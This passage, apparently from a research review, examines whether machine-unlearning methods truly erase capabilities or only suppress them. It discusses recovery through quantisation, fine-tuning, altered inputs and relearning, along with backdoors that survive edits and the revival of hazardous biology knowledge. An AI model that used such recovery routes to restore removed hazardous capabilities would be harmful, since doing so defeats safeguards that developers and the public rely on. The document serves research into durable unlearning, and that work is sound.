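To find the features for birds, they calculated two numbers for each feature: precision P, the probability that the picture shows a bird when the feature is active, and recall R, the probability that the feature is active when the picture shows a bird. They ranked the features by

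F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

and kept the best 20. A feature that responds to every picture has high recall but low precision, so it ranks low. Switching off the chosen features in the original network reduced its accuracy on birds by 95 to 99 percentage points, depending on the layer, and changed its accuracy on the other classes by less than 0.3 points. The features therefore did have a specific effect.

For the restoration, they ran the same picture through the original and the unlearned network. At one layer, they changed each chosen feature of the unlearned network to

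new value = u + α(o − u)

where u is its value in the unlearned network, o is its value in the original, and α is 10. They then let the unlearned network's remaining layers finish the calculation. The table shows accuracy on birds, in percent, for eight of the methods:

| Method | Before restoration | Layer 8 restored | Layer 9 restored | Layer 10 restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without birds | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
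| Random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
| Fine-tuning on other classes | 46.9 | 45.9 | 51.3 | 94.0 |
| CF-K | 12.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 27.2 |
| Bad-T | 9.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80 percent after restoration in at least one layer. The same eight did so again when the team made the network forget petrol pumps using ImageNette, a set of larger pictures. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress a class without deleting its features, and that EU-K, which resets layers to random weights and retrains them, comes closest to deletion.

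The retraining result casts doubt on this interpretation. The retrained network started from the pretrained one and never saw the CIFAR-10 birds, yet restoration raised its accuracy from 0 to between 95.7 and 99.6 percent. Jang and colleagues attribute this to robust features that the network learned in pretraining and that retraining did not remove. This is plausible, since ImageNet-21K contains many pictures of birds. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that even a network trained from scratch on other classes would have some useful features.

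But pretraining can't be the whole explanation. It may have taught the network what birds look like, but not which of the ten CIFAR-10 outputs stands for "bird", and that output was never the right answer during retraining. The amplified features may have lowered the other nine scores so far that the "bird" output had the highest score.

The procedure could also have supplied the missing information itself. The original network has already recognised the bird, and the formula passes the result on by adding ten times the difference between the two networks' feature values to the unlearned network's value. If a feature's value is 2 in the original and 0.5 in the unlearned network, the new value is 0.5 + 10 × 1.5 = 15.5, far above anything in the original. In the experiments that used light to revive mice's memories, by contrast, the stimulated cells belonged to the animal being tested.

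The formula also makes the test classify a clear case of suppression as deletion. If unlearning changes only the last layer, u equals o at every earlier layer, so the procedure changes nothing and accuracy stays at 0. This could explain EU-K's perfect score. The paper does not state how many layers the team reset, but if they were all later than the layer under test, restoration was bound to fail. If the reset included that layer, the failure shows that the new layers couldn't use the old features, but earlier layers might still have represented birds.

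The missing control is a network that was never trained on the class at any stage, including pretraining. An unrelated network wouldn't work, because separately trained networks arrange their activations differently and restoration might fail for that reason alone. A fairer design would remove every bird from the pretraining data, then fine-tune one copy of the network with birds and another without. If copying features from the first copy to the second enabled the second to recognize birds, the procedure would be supplying the information. If it didn't, the pretraining explanation would be much stronger. Running the test with α = 1 would also show how much the result depends on amplification.

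### Recovery by compression

Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Zhang and colleagues found that this can undo unlearning. With unlearning methods that also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21 percent of the unwanted knowledge before quantisation and 83 percent after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

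The table shows how closely models could continue passages from the Harry Potter novels, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a constraint on other text | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Never trained on the novels during fine-tuning | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

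Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains a model to treat the unwanted text as a bad answer. The last row is the control that the restoration experiment lacked, a model never trained on the novels. Rounding did not help that model, so the recovered text must have come from something that remained in the unlearned models. The test uses no new data and copies nothing from the original model.

The proposed mechanism is simple. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight w with

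Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0. At 8 bits the step is about 1.56. If weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, a small change of size d alters the rounded value with probability d/Δ. A change of 0.5 therefore has a 2 percent chance of having that effect at 4 bits and a 32 percent chance at 8 bits. Zhang and colleagues point out that unlearning usually uses very small learning rates to avoid damaging the model. The weights change little, so after rounding to 4 bits the unlearned model is nearly identical to the rounded original, which still has the knowledge.

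Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to 0, can have a similar effect if unlearning mostly changed small weights. These weights were also close to 0 before unlearning, so setting them to 0 nearly undoes the change.

Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven methods on an 8-billion-weight model and again found that 8-bit rounding was harmless while 4-bit rounding brought unwanted content back. But small weight changes may not be the only cause. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) suggests that unlearning leaves the weights in a narrow region where the model forgets, so a slight disturbance pushes them out. If so, random noise of the same size as the rounding error should also revive the knowledge. Noise should be less effective at this if rounding works by erasing the changes, because noise doesn't systematically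 return weights to their old values.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) checks this more directly by counting the edited weights that changed by at least half a rounding step. Its method concentrates the changes in selected layers and produced more such edits there than methods that spread changes over the whole network. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) describes a method that sets a minimum size for each edit. With this method, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell slightly further after 4-bit rounding instead of recovering.

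A method whose effects survive rounding may only have made larger changes to the model, without erasing anything. Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, uses a higher learning rate on the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. In Reisizadeh and colleagues' tests on news articles, a model treated with SURE scored 0 for reproducing the text, but brief retraining on a small part of the unwanted material raised the score to 39.5.

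### Slightly altered inputs

An unlearned model may fail on a picture but recognise a nearly identical one. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this residual knowledge. They add small random changes to a forgotten picture and calculate

r = P(unlearned model is right) / P(retrained model is right)

If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 altered copies and the retrained one recognises 75, r is 1.2. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still contains more information about the picture than a model never trained on it.

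One study made networks forget half the pictures in one class of CIFAR-10. All the networks started from random weights, so pretraining could not have contributed to what they retained. When the forgotten pictures were altered too slightly for a person to notice, more than 7 percent of them showed residual knowledge. Fine-tuning on the remaining pictures left about as much residual knowledge as the original network had. Gradient ascent made the network do worse on the forgotten pictures, even unaltered, than a network that had never seen them.

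EU-K looks less successful here than in the restoration experiment. The version Hsu and colleagues tested still classified 98.9 percent of the forgotten pictures correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the retrained network. They attribute this to information in the earlier layers, which the method left unchanged. The task was different, though, because the network was supposed to forget particular pictures but still recognise their class.

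An average r slightly above 1 is weak evidence by itself. Suppose one model scores 90 and 60 on two pictures, and another scores 60 and 90. The ratios of their scores are 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08 even though the models do equally well overall. Comparing two independently retrained networks would show how large this effect is.

Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement between unlearned and retrained models is "inevitable", even when the two meet the mathematical standard for being nearly indistinguishable. The guarantee is weaker than "inevitable" suggests. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of disagreement is at most about 0.02 percent. The disagreement also need not involve remembering the forgotten picture. The measurements are therefore better evidence of residual knowledge than the theorem.

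### What a failed probe leaves open

A failed probe shows that this kind of predictor, trained in this way, could not read the information from that layer. The information may be in another layer, or in a form the probe can't use, as RMU's results with linear and text-writing probes suggest. The failure also means little if the network is broken. After one method, UNSIR, Yong and colleagues' probe scored 54.2 percent on the forgotten class, fairly close to the baseline, but only 23.9 percent on the classes the network was meant to keep. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found the same two outcomes at larger scale. Leading methods either degraded the network's representations or changed only its classifier.

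If a probe does no better on a network that otherwise works well than on a retrained one, the result is more informative, but it doesn't show that the two networks are alike. In Yong and colleagues' experiment, the SCRUB network passed this test, yet its representations of the forgotten pictures were arranged very differently from those in any of ten retrained networks. This difference doesn't show that the SCRUB network had kept knowledge of the class. When the team trained it on five of the forgotten pictures, it regained 90 percent accuracy on the class within 4 to 5 passes through them, while the retrained networks that reached that accuracy needed 44 to 48. But its accuracy on every other class fell to 0, so it had probably learned to give the same answer to everything.

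Probes become less reliable once developers train models to defeat them. Reisizadeh and colleagues' method, PARS, repeatedly trains probes on the unwanted text and changes the model so that the probes fail. On news articles, PARS resisted relearning better than the alternatives. It scored 26.8 for reproducing the text after retraining, compared with 39.5 for SURE. On TOFU, PARS and ordinary NPO both scored 20.4 after relearning.

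## Comparing an altered model with one that never learned

The strongest comparison available for networks is with a reference model that never learned the unwanted material. Developers can train a model to defeat a particular probe or resist a particular relearning test, but making it resemble the reference on every test at once is much harder. If both models start from the same initial weights, any difference between them comes from the unwanted material, the attempt to remove it, or chance. Training several reference models with different random choices shows how much chance contributes.

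With a rat, experimenters cannot observe what the treated animal's brain would be like if it had never heard the tone. An untrained rat is a different animal with its own genes and history, so they have to compare group averages. Those averages can show that treated rats relearn no faster than untrained rats learn.

### Why a match on outputs is weak evidence

Models are easiest to compare by their outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested how well matching outputs indicate whether a capability has been erased. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. Then they trained a copy of the bilingual model to match the reference's next-word probabilities in both languages, until almost no difference remained. They trained a network with random starting weights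 in the same way.

All three models now behaved almost identically. But when the team trained them on Korean for 500 steps, the copy of the bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at similar speeds. The result was the same when the unwanted skills were multiplication and division. A model can therefore match the reference on the material it was supposed to lose and still relearn that material much faster than the reference learns it.

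Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that no test of outputs alone can rule out that the original model's features remain in the altered one. Any model that gives the desired outputs can be given an extra hidden layer that contains all the original model's features and connects to the output with weights of 0. The outputs stay exactly the same, but a probe of the hidden layer can read whatever it could read from the original.

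That network is contrived, but the team found the same problem after a practical edit. They trained image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give the attacker's chosen answer when a picture contains a certain trigger. Editing one layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5 and 7.8 percent, depending on the trigger. After an edit to the last layer, one training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned pictures raised the rate to between 76 and 100 percent. Networks that had never had the backdoor stayed at 1 to 2 percent after the same step, so the edited networks could not have learned the backdoor from those eight pictures alone.

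A convincing comparison needs relearning curves and internal structure as well as outputs. Comparing individual weights is of little use because separately trained networks arrange the same knowledge differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained five networks without pictures of the digit 3 and recorded the range of their probe scores. They then tried 14 ways of making a network forget the digit. Almost all of them cut accuracy on it to 0.6 percent or less, but no approximate method stayed within these five networks' range on every probe. Some methods produced scores above the range, which suggests that they had hidden the digit, while others produced scores below it because they had removed more than retraining without the digit would.

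### Networks that allow exact deletion

For one kind of network, a match with retraining is certain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these networks "written", because the designers fix most of the calculation before seeing any data. In their main example, 544 hand-designed filters detect edges and colours in a picture, and a fixed calculation turns the results into a list φ of 1,024 numbers. Only the last layer, W, depends on the training data:

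W = (G + λI)⁻¹B, where G = Σφφᵀ and B = Σφyᵀ

Here y is the correct label, and λ is a setting that keeps the weights small. The weights depend on the data only through the two sums, G and B, so subtracting a picture's contribution from each sum gives the weights that retraining without it would give. Suppose three examples have a single feature, with values 1, 2 and 3, and labels 1, 3 and 5. With λ = 1, G is 14, B is 22 and W is 22/15, or about 1.47. Deleting the third example leaves G = 5, B = 7 and W = 7/6, the same weight that training on only the first two would produce.

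Choices that depend on the data are harder to undo. Training also involves testing several values to choose λ and using the network to label extra pictures, so a deletion could change λ or the labels. The team calculates how far a deletion can move any score and rechecks only the choices that were close enough to change. For all 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched retraining apart from rounding error.

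But the fully written network classifies only 49 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Using a pretrained network to produce the features raises accuracy to about 98 percent, but then the guarantee doesn't cover anything the pretrained network learned. The team tested no language models. For now, exact deletion is available only in networks that lack most of what makes large networks useful.

### When retraining has no single answer

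For ordinary networks, the usual target is retrain equivalence, meaning that the altered model makes nearly the same predictions as one retrained without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, measure the distance from this target by

d = (1/m) Σ ‖altered model's prediction − retrained model's prediction‖²

averaged over m test inputs, and require d to be below a chosen limit. They argue that this target relies on a false assumption, that a model's behaviour depends only on which data it was trained on and not on their order. Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on safety.

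Yu and colleagues prove that order matters for a simple linear model. Suppose two models learn the same datasets in opposite orders, and their weights differ by Δ₀. If both then undergo gradient ascent on the same forget set, the difference after t steps is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀

where M depends on the forget set and the step size. In the directions that the forget set affects, the difference grows exponentially. At 10 percent per step, a difference of 0.01 becomes about 1.17 after 50 steps. Eventually the models are too far apart for both to be close to the same retrained model.

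This impossibility proof is less damaging than it sounds, because it describes what happens after enough steps, and prolonged gradient ascent ruins a model anyway. Each model might still pass close to the target at an earlier step, but nobody could recognise that step without the reference.

The language-model experiments address this with short unlearning runs. Yu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 14 billion weights in four stages: instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied only the position of the refusal stage, then tried to make the models unlearn it. Without that stage, all versions of a model have the same three stages in the same order, so they should share the same reference model, one never trained on refusals. Yet the versions diverged within a few steps of unlearning. For some models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics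 accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points with the position of the refusal stage.

In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, the model unlearned refusals most slowly when it had learned them last. In one 8-billion-parameter model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first, but by 2.9 when it had learned them last. The reported pattern in animals is the opposite, since their older memories often seem harder to disrupt.

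Training order also affected how far the forgetting extended. In a smaller experiment, the team taught a model two wordings of each unsafe answer and made it unlearn one. The other wording survived after four of six training orders but also became unlikely after the remaining two.

Yu and colleagues conclude that an unlearning method can have at most two of three properties: it uses only the forget set, it works without knowledge of the model's training history, and it matches retraining. Their argument doesn't cover methods that also use the data to be kept, or that prepare for removal during training. Developers who can't use either kind of method need a weaker target. They could reasonably require that the altered model relearn the missing material no faster than a reference model never trained on it (savings of about 0), and that its probe scores fall within the range of several such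 references. Two models could both meet this standard and still differ in mathematics.

### Leaving the material out of pretraining

The surest way to get a model without a capability is never to teach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, and more than 90 percent of documents passed without further checks. A small classifier could then decide which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

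The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text removed from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times what models with safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text also did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

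Some attacks raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to rate each answer separately. The team suspects the models had learned test-taking tricks. On the biology part of WMDP, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, well above chance, so a retrained model could reach about that score without recovering any knowledge of biology.

The filtered models could also answer questions when given a passage containing the answer. This matters for safety because a model with a search tool can look up what it doesn't know. But it isn't evidence of hidden knowledge, since a person who never studied virology can also find an answer in a textbook.

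Filtering training data can't remove anything from an existing model, but researchers can use a model trained on filtered data as a reference for unlearning. They can apply an unlearning method to its unfiltered counterpart and compare the two. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models partly for this kind of work.

### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean suggests a way to remove a capability after training. A network that started from random weights could copy the reference model's behaviour without gaining a head start in learning Korean. Perhaps it could also copy an ordinary unlearned model without gaining that head start, in which case nobody would need to build the reference model.

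In one experiment, researchers suppressed an unwanted skill in a model with a standard unlearning method, then used distillation to train a network with random initial weights to match that model's outputs. The new network relearned the skill much more slowly than the first model, and in some cases about as slowly as a network trained on data filtered to remove the skill.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, replaces the suppressed weights θ with

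(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old network to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. The damaged network then learns to copy the suppressed one. To judge the result, they calculated

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_suppressed) / (P_filtered − P_suppressed)

where P is performance on the unwanted skill after relearning. A score of 0 means no improvement over suppression, and 1 means that the network does as well as one trained on filtered data. Robustness rose with α, and so did the cost. At its strongest, UNDO matched filtering with 60 to 80 percent of the computing needed for retraining, and it needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

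The results for hazardous knowledge were weaker. On Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion weights, the team used α = 0.25 and β = 0, which only shrinks every weight by a quarter. This slowed relearning on WMDP but lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, by 4.88 percent, and other methods achieved a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues think the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015 percent as much text as pretraining. They may be right, but the method has not yet been shown to work on large pretrained models.

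### Confining a capability to removable parts

Filters for unwanted documents make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien's classifier catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents, more than half of what it flags is harmless. Developers can instead let the model learn the material, but only in a part that they can later delete.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this approach, in which the type of training example determines which weights can change. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, reserves some of the network's weights for the unwanted subject. Examples known to be about that subject can change only the reserved weights. For examples known to be about other subjects, the reserved weights are temporarily set to 0, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Examples whose subject is uncertain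 can change any weight. After training, the developers set the reserved weights to 0 permanently.

The method tolerates some labelling mistakes because unlabelled examples of the unwanted subject still mainly change the reserved weights, which have already begun to specialise in it. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, less of the subject leaked into the other weights in larger models.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They then measured how many tokens of biology text each altered model needed to reach the performance of a model trained normally. One filter removed only biology articles, while a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The last column gives savings with the strictly filtered model as the reference:

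| Method | Tokens needed (millions) | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 | 0.86 |
| Filtering out biology | 85 | 0.08 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 | 0.00 |
| Strict filtering | 92 | 0 by definition |

By this measure, selective gradient masking left the model with no detectable head start. The method needed about 6 percent more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects. It is also untested on large models, and before training begins, developers must decide what they might later want to remove. *Gradient Routing* compares this choice to designing a network's architecture, which depends on intuition and trial and error. One of its experiments confined the capability to attention heads, the units that combine information from different words, and deleting those heads badly damaged other abilities.

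*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method that is meant to avoid the need to decide in advance. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks called experts. The developers find the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does, add copies of them, and weaken the originals. During further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts, while ordinary text changes only the old ones and can't use the new ones. The developers then cut out the new experts and apply RMU lightly to clean up hazardous knowledge that remains elsewhere in the model.

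In one version of Qwen3.5, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than 3 points. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised accuracy on the biology questions from 32.4 to 42.8 percent, compared with 44.1 to 78.3 percent for RMU alone.

These figures are impressive, but the comparison favours REX. Its procedure reattaches the removable experts before further training and detaches them again afterwards, which removes much of any hazardous knowledge that returns. Someone who downloaded the public version would not have those experts to detach, so 42.8 percent may understate how much that person could recover.

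### Edits meant to be irreversible

Most developers who want to remove a capability already have a trained model and would like to change it as little as possible. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary unlearning soon makes the relevant parts of a network inactive, after which developers can no longer use gradients to locate them. The MUDMAN method therefore trains a copy of the model on the unwanted material to reactivate those parts, then uses the copy to calculate which weight changes would weaken the capability.

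The method rescales the weight changes used for unlearning to a constant size, because they would otherwise shrink as unlearning progressed. It then applies a change to the original model only if training on the material to be kept would push that weight in the same direction, and leaves the weight as it is if the directions differ.

Sondej and colleagues tested MUDMAN on models with up to about a billion weights, rejecting any biology run in which MMLU accuracy fell by more than one percentage point. They report a 40 percent improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains an adversarial copy, but they left out TAR's first step. Their main baseline was a model with no unlearning, not one that had never learned biology, so the results show greater resistance to relearning but can't be used to calculate savings. They acknowledge that they haven't settled whether MUDMAN removes capabilities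 or just makes them harder to recover, and they recommend Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts.

In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) use a method called LOCUS to try to find a capability before changing it. They pair each hazardous question with a similar harmless one and swap activations between the two to find which parts of the network affect the hazardous answer. Within those parts, they find the main directions in which the paired activations differ, and remove from the weights the portion of those directions that doesn't overlap with other abilities. They then run gradient updates on about 1 percent of the weights in those parts, leaving out directions that would disturb other abilities.

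For Qwen3-8B, this took 32.5 minutes on one graphics processor. Das and Roy compare this with 18.5 hours for "full retraining", but one processor could not pretrain an 8-billion-weight model in that time, so this isn't the cost of a never-trained reference. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on 100 hazardous biology examples. The table gives accuracy on biology questions, in percent, where the original model scored 64.8:

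| Method | Other abilities retained | Before fine-tuning | After 25 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 87.4 | 38.9 | 61.0 | 64.5 |
| Disrupting activations | 94.0 | 42.3 | 55.6 | 63.8 |
| LOCUS | 95.8 | 37.8 | 44.5 | 58.4 |

LOCUS did the least damage and slowed recovery the most, but after 100 steps of fine-tuning the model had regained 76 percent of the accuracy it had lost. Learning to pick the longest answer could explain a rise to about 46 percent, but probably not the rise to 58.4 percent. Before the fine-tuning, linear probes of the edited layers had scored only 31.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the probe results had also misleadingly suggested erasure. Das and Roy accept that LOCUS makes the capability harder to recover but does not delete it irreversibly.

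### What the durable methods share

Filtering, gradient masking and distillation into a new network come closest to producing a model that never learned the unwanted material. In each case, that material either never shaped most of the final weights or shaped only weights that the developers discarded. LOCUS keeps most of the old weights, and its effect fades within 100 steps.

A likely explanation is that training for prediction makes the same weights support many behaviours, rather than storing capabilities separately. What people recognise as one capability arises from this shared structure, so removing that capability thoroughly means rebuilding much of the structure. Suppressing it takes only a small change near the output, which further training can easily reverse. If this is right, durable unlearning with little compute may be impossible for most capabilities of a large model. Damaging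 the network would then be necessary but not sufficient, because the repaired network would still have to pass a relearning test.

Das and Roy's measurements partly support this view. In Qwen3-8B, the most important 20 percent of the network's parts accounted for about 58 percent of the effect on hazardous answers. The capability was concentrated enough to be worth targeting but too spread out to remove cleanly.

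Some results count against a strict version of the rule. Two of the methods that Deeb and Roger tested nearly erased invented birthdays without replacing any weights, and in Samanta and colleagues' autoencoders, ordinary training almost eliminated an unwanted feature once the encoder could change. But neither the birthdays nor the feature was part of a structure that supported much else. The model had learned the birthdays in a brief round of fine-tuning, and the feature was of no use to the network's other outputs. REX would be a stronger counter-example because it starts with knowledge from pretraining and keeps most of the old weights. It would first have to withstand training on hazardous data without its removable experts.

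Giving a network new weights doesn't guarantee erasure either. Resetting only the later layers of a classifier left information in the earlier ones. A distilled network can learn the unwanted skill from its teacher. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the unlearning method RMU left the teacher with 6.8 percent accuracy on multiplication and division, compared with 1.3 percent for another method, and the network trained to copy the RMU model was less resistant to relearning. Even retraining from scratch fails if the unwanted examples remain in the data. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified only a tenth of the poisoned pictures and retrained without them, the backdoor still worked 76 to 100 percent of the time.

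## How a reactivation experiment on a model could be run

Some laboratories have found that a reminder makes certain animal memories easier to disrupt. If networks behaved the same way, a developer could briefly activate a capability and then destroy it with a change that would otherwise have little effect. No published experiment appears to have tested this on a trained model's weights, and there is a basic reason to doubt the analogy.

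### What a reminder could change in a network

Running a network on an input (a forward pass) does not change its weights. Copies saved before and after the pass are identical, so any later intervention would affect both in the same way. An ordinary network therefore has no unstable period after use.

Programmers have built some AI agents' memory systems so that a memory can be changed for a period after it is retrieved. In *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026), this period lasts 60 minutes by default. *Retrieval-Driven Memory Reconsolidation for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that reorganises part of its memory after each retrieval. Both systems change stored records outside the model, not its weights. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) is more closely related to changing weights, but it cites extinction after a reminder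 only as an analogy for its method.

A reminder could still matter in less direct ways. It could show an experimenter which weights a capability uses, or determine the size and direction of the gradient that a later intervention follows. It could also leave a temporary record in the optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes. The common optimiser Adam changes each weight by roughly

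step = η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v is a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, each step keeps 90 percent of the old m and 99.9 percent of the old v. Half of a reminder's effect on m disappears within about 7 steps, but half of its effect on v lasts for about 700.

This time window is real, but a recent reminder may protect a capability from unlearning instead of making it easier to erase. If the reminder produces large gradients in the weights that the capability uses, v rises for those weights and later steps become smaller. For example, raising v from 1 to 4 halves the step size. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* ruled out any such carry-over by resetting Adam's averages before fine-tuning.

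### Computational models of reconsolidation

Helfer and Shultz (2019), in *Neural-network models of memory consolidation and reconsolidation*, explain why ordinary artificial networks can't reproduce instability after a reminder. These networks describe each connection by one number, its strength, and a single number can't represent a connection that is strong but about to fade. Helfer and Shultz therefore gave each connection a capacity, an on-off switch for long-term stability, and two kinds of AMPA receptor, one lasting and one short-lived. The connection's strength is the total number of receptors:

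w = lasting receptors + short-lived receptors

Suppose a connection has 90 lasting receptors and 10 short-lived ones. A reminder turns the switch off and replaces most of the lasting receptors with short-lived ones, leaving perhaps 10 lasting and 90 short-lived. The connection still has 100 receptors, so it is as strong as before and recall is normal. If signals from the hippocampus then turn the switch back on, lasting receptors return. Without those signals, nearly all the receptors disappear and the memory fades.

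*A Computational Model of Systems Memory Reconsolidation* (Helfer and Shultz, 2019) reports 100 simulated runs in which removing the hippocampus soon after a reminder severely impaired recall, while removing it later did not. This matches experiments reviewed in the paper, in which hippocampal damage right after a reminder caused amnesia for fears 30 or 45 days old. The model also predicts that a drug that keeps lasting receptors in place would prevent the amnesia. De Oliveira and colleagues later found such protection in rats, though they used ZIP instead of removing the hippocampus.

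However, the model may not describe erasure. Learning raises a connection's capacity, and Helfer and Shultz describe no rule that lowers it again. If the capacity remains, a little further training could refill the empty slots, and savings would be high.

A reminder can also matter without destabilising anything. In the theory proposed in *The computational nature of memory modification*, an animal groups its experiences by their hidden causes and keeps a separate set of associations for each cause. Extinction usually leads it to infer a new cause, which leaves the old fear alone. A reminder can make the old cause seem active again, so that whatever the animal learns next changes the old associations. Before the animal considers what it currently sees and hears, the weight it gives to each cause is

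old cause: Σ 1/(time since each earlier trial with that cause)

new cause: α

where α is a constant. Suppose three trials with shocks took place 25 hours ago and α is 0.1. The old cause has a weight of 3/25 = 0.12, or about 55 percent of the total. If the animal also attributed a reminder one hour ago to the old cause, its weight rises to 1.12, or about 92 percent.

But the reminder is also a trial without a shock, so the theory has to explain why giving it first works better than starting with extinction. Its explanation assumes that the animal alternates between inferring causes and adjusting associations. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* reproduces the time window with a related model. In that model, the fear association ended up weaker when 5 units of time separated the reminder from extinction than when 1 or 100 did. In *A Mismatch-Based Model for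 Memory Reconsolidation and Extinction in Attractor Networks* (Osan, Tort and Amaral, 2011), the outcome depends on how much the reminder differs from the stored memory.

These theories suggest a more realistic role for a reminder in a network. It could steer later training to change the weights that already support a capability, rather than only add something that overrides them.

### Extinction tests on transformers

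Some parts of a transformer do change during use. As a model reads a prompt, its attention layers form temporary associations between items, and Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, tested these associations with procedures from animal learning. A standard transformer keeps a representation of every earlier token. Linear transformers compress the associations into a table of numbers, S, which one variant, DeltaNet, updates by

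S ← S + β kᵀ(v − kS)

Here k is the cue, v is the outcome, and β is the learning rate. Qiao proves that this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which treats extinction as unlearning. If a cue starts to predict a different outcome, each new pairing multiplies the old association by 1 − β. With β = 0.3, eight pairings leave 0.7⁸, or about 6 percent, of it.

Trained one-layer models behaved much as this predicts. After a cue was paired five times with one outcome and then five times with another, DeltaNet retained 6.5 percent of the first association and standard attention retained 67.6 percent. In extinction, however, when the cue no longer predicted anything, standard attention lost 94.2 percent of its response to the cue, while DeltaNet lost only 13.9 percent.

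Qiao then tested for renewal by training an association in one context, extinguishing it in another and returning to the first. The response rose by 38.8 percent in one-layer models with standard attention and by 43.8 percent in two-layer ones, beyond what the cue and context could explain separately. Most models with error-correcting rules such as DeltaNet's showed no renewal. The models with standard attention had suppressed the association but kept the tokens it came from, so the almost complete extinction of the response did not reliably show what they still stored.

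The study also shows that an apparent recovery can easily be an artefact. Two-layer DeltaNet models first appeared to recover by 8.11 percent after a delay. The largest rise fell to 0.29 percent once Qiao kept the tests within positions the models had seen in training and subtracted their response to a cue that had never appeared. Of 21 settings, 20 passed an equivalence test with a fixed margin of 5 percent. In a later test with blank tokens during the delay, however, some models recovered by 12.4 percent more than their controls. These results concern memory that lasts only as long as the prompt, and permanent weights may behave differently.

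### Finding the weights behind a capability

In *AI Engram* (2026), Kwon, Kim and colleagues come closest to using a reminder as a map. They adapt four criteria from neuroscience: a trace should be specific to its target, reproduce the network's internal response to it, produce the behaviour when added, and abolish it when removed. To find the trace, they run examples of the target and of other material through the network once. The part they subtract from each weight matrix W is

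W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

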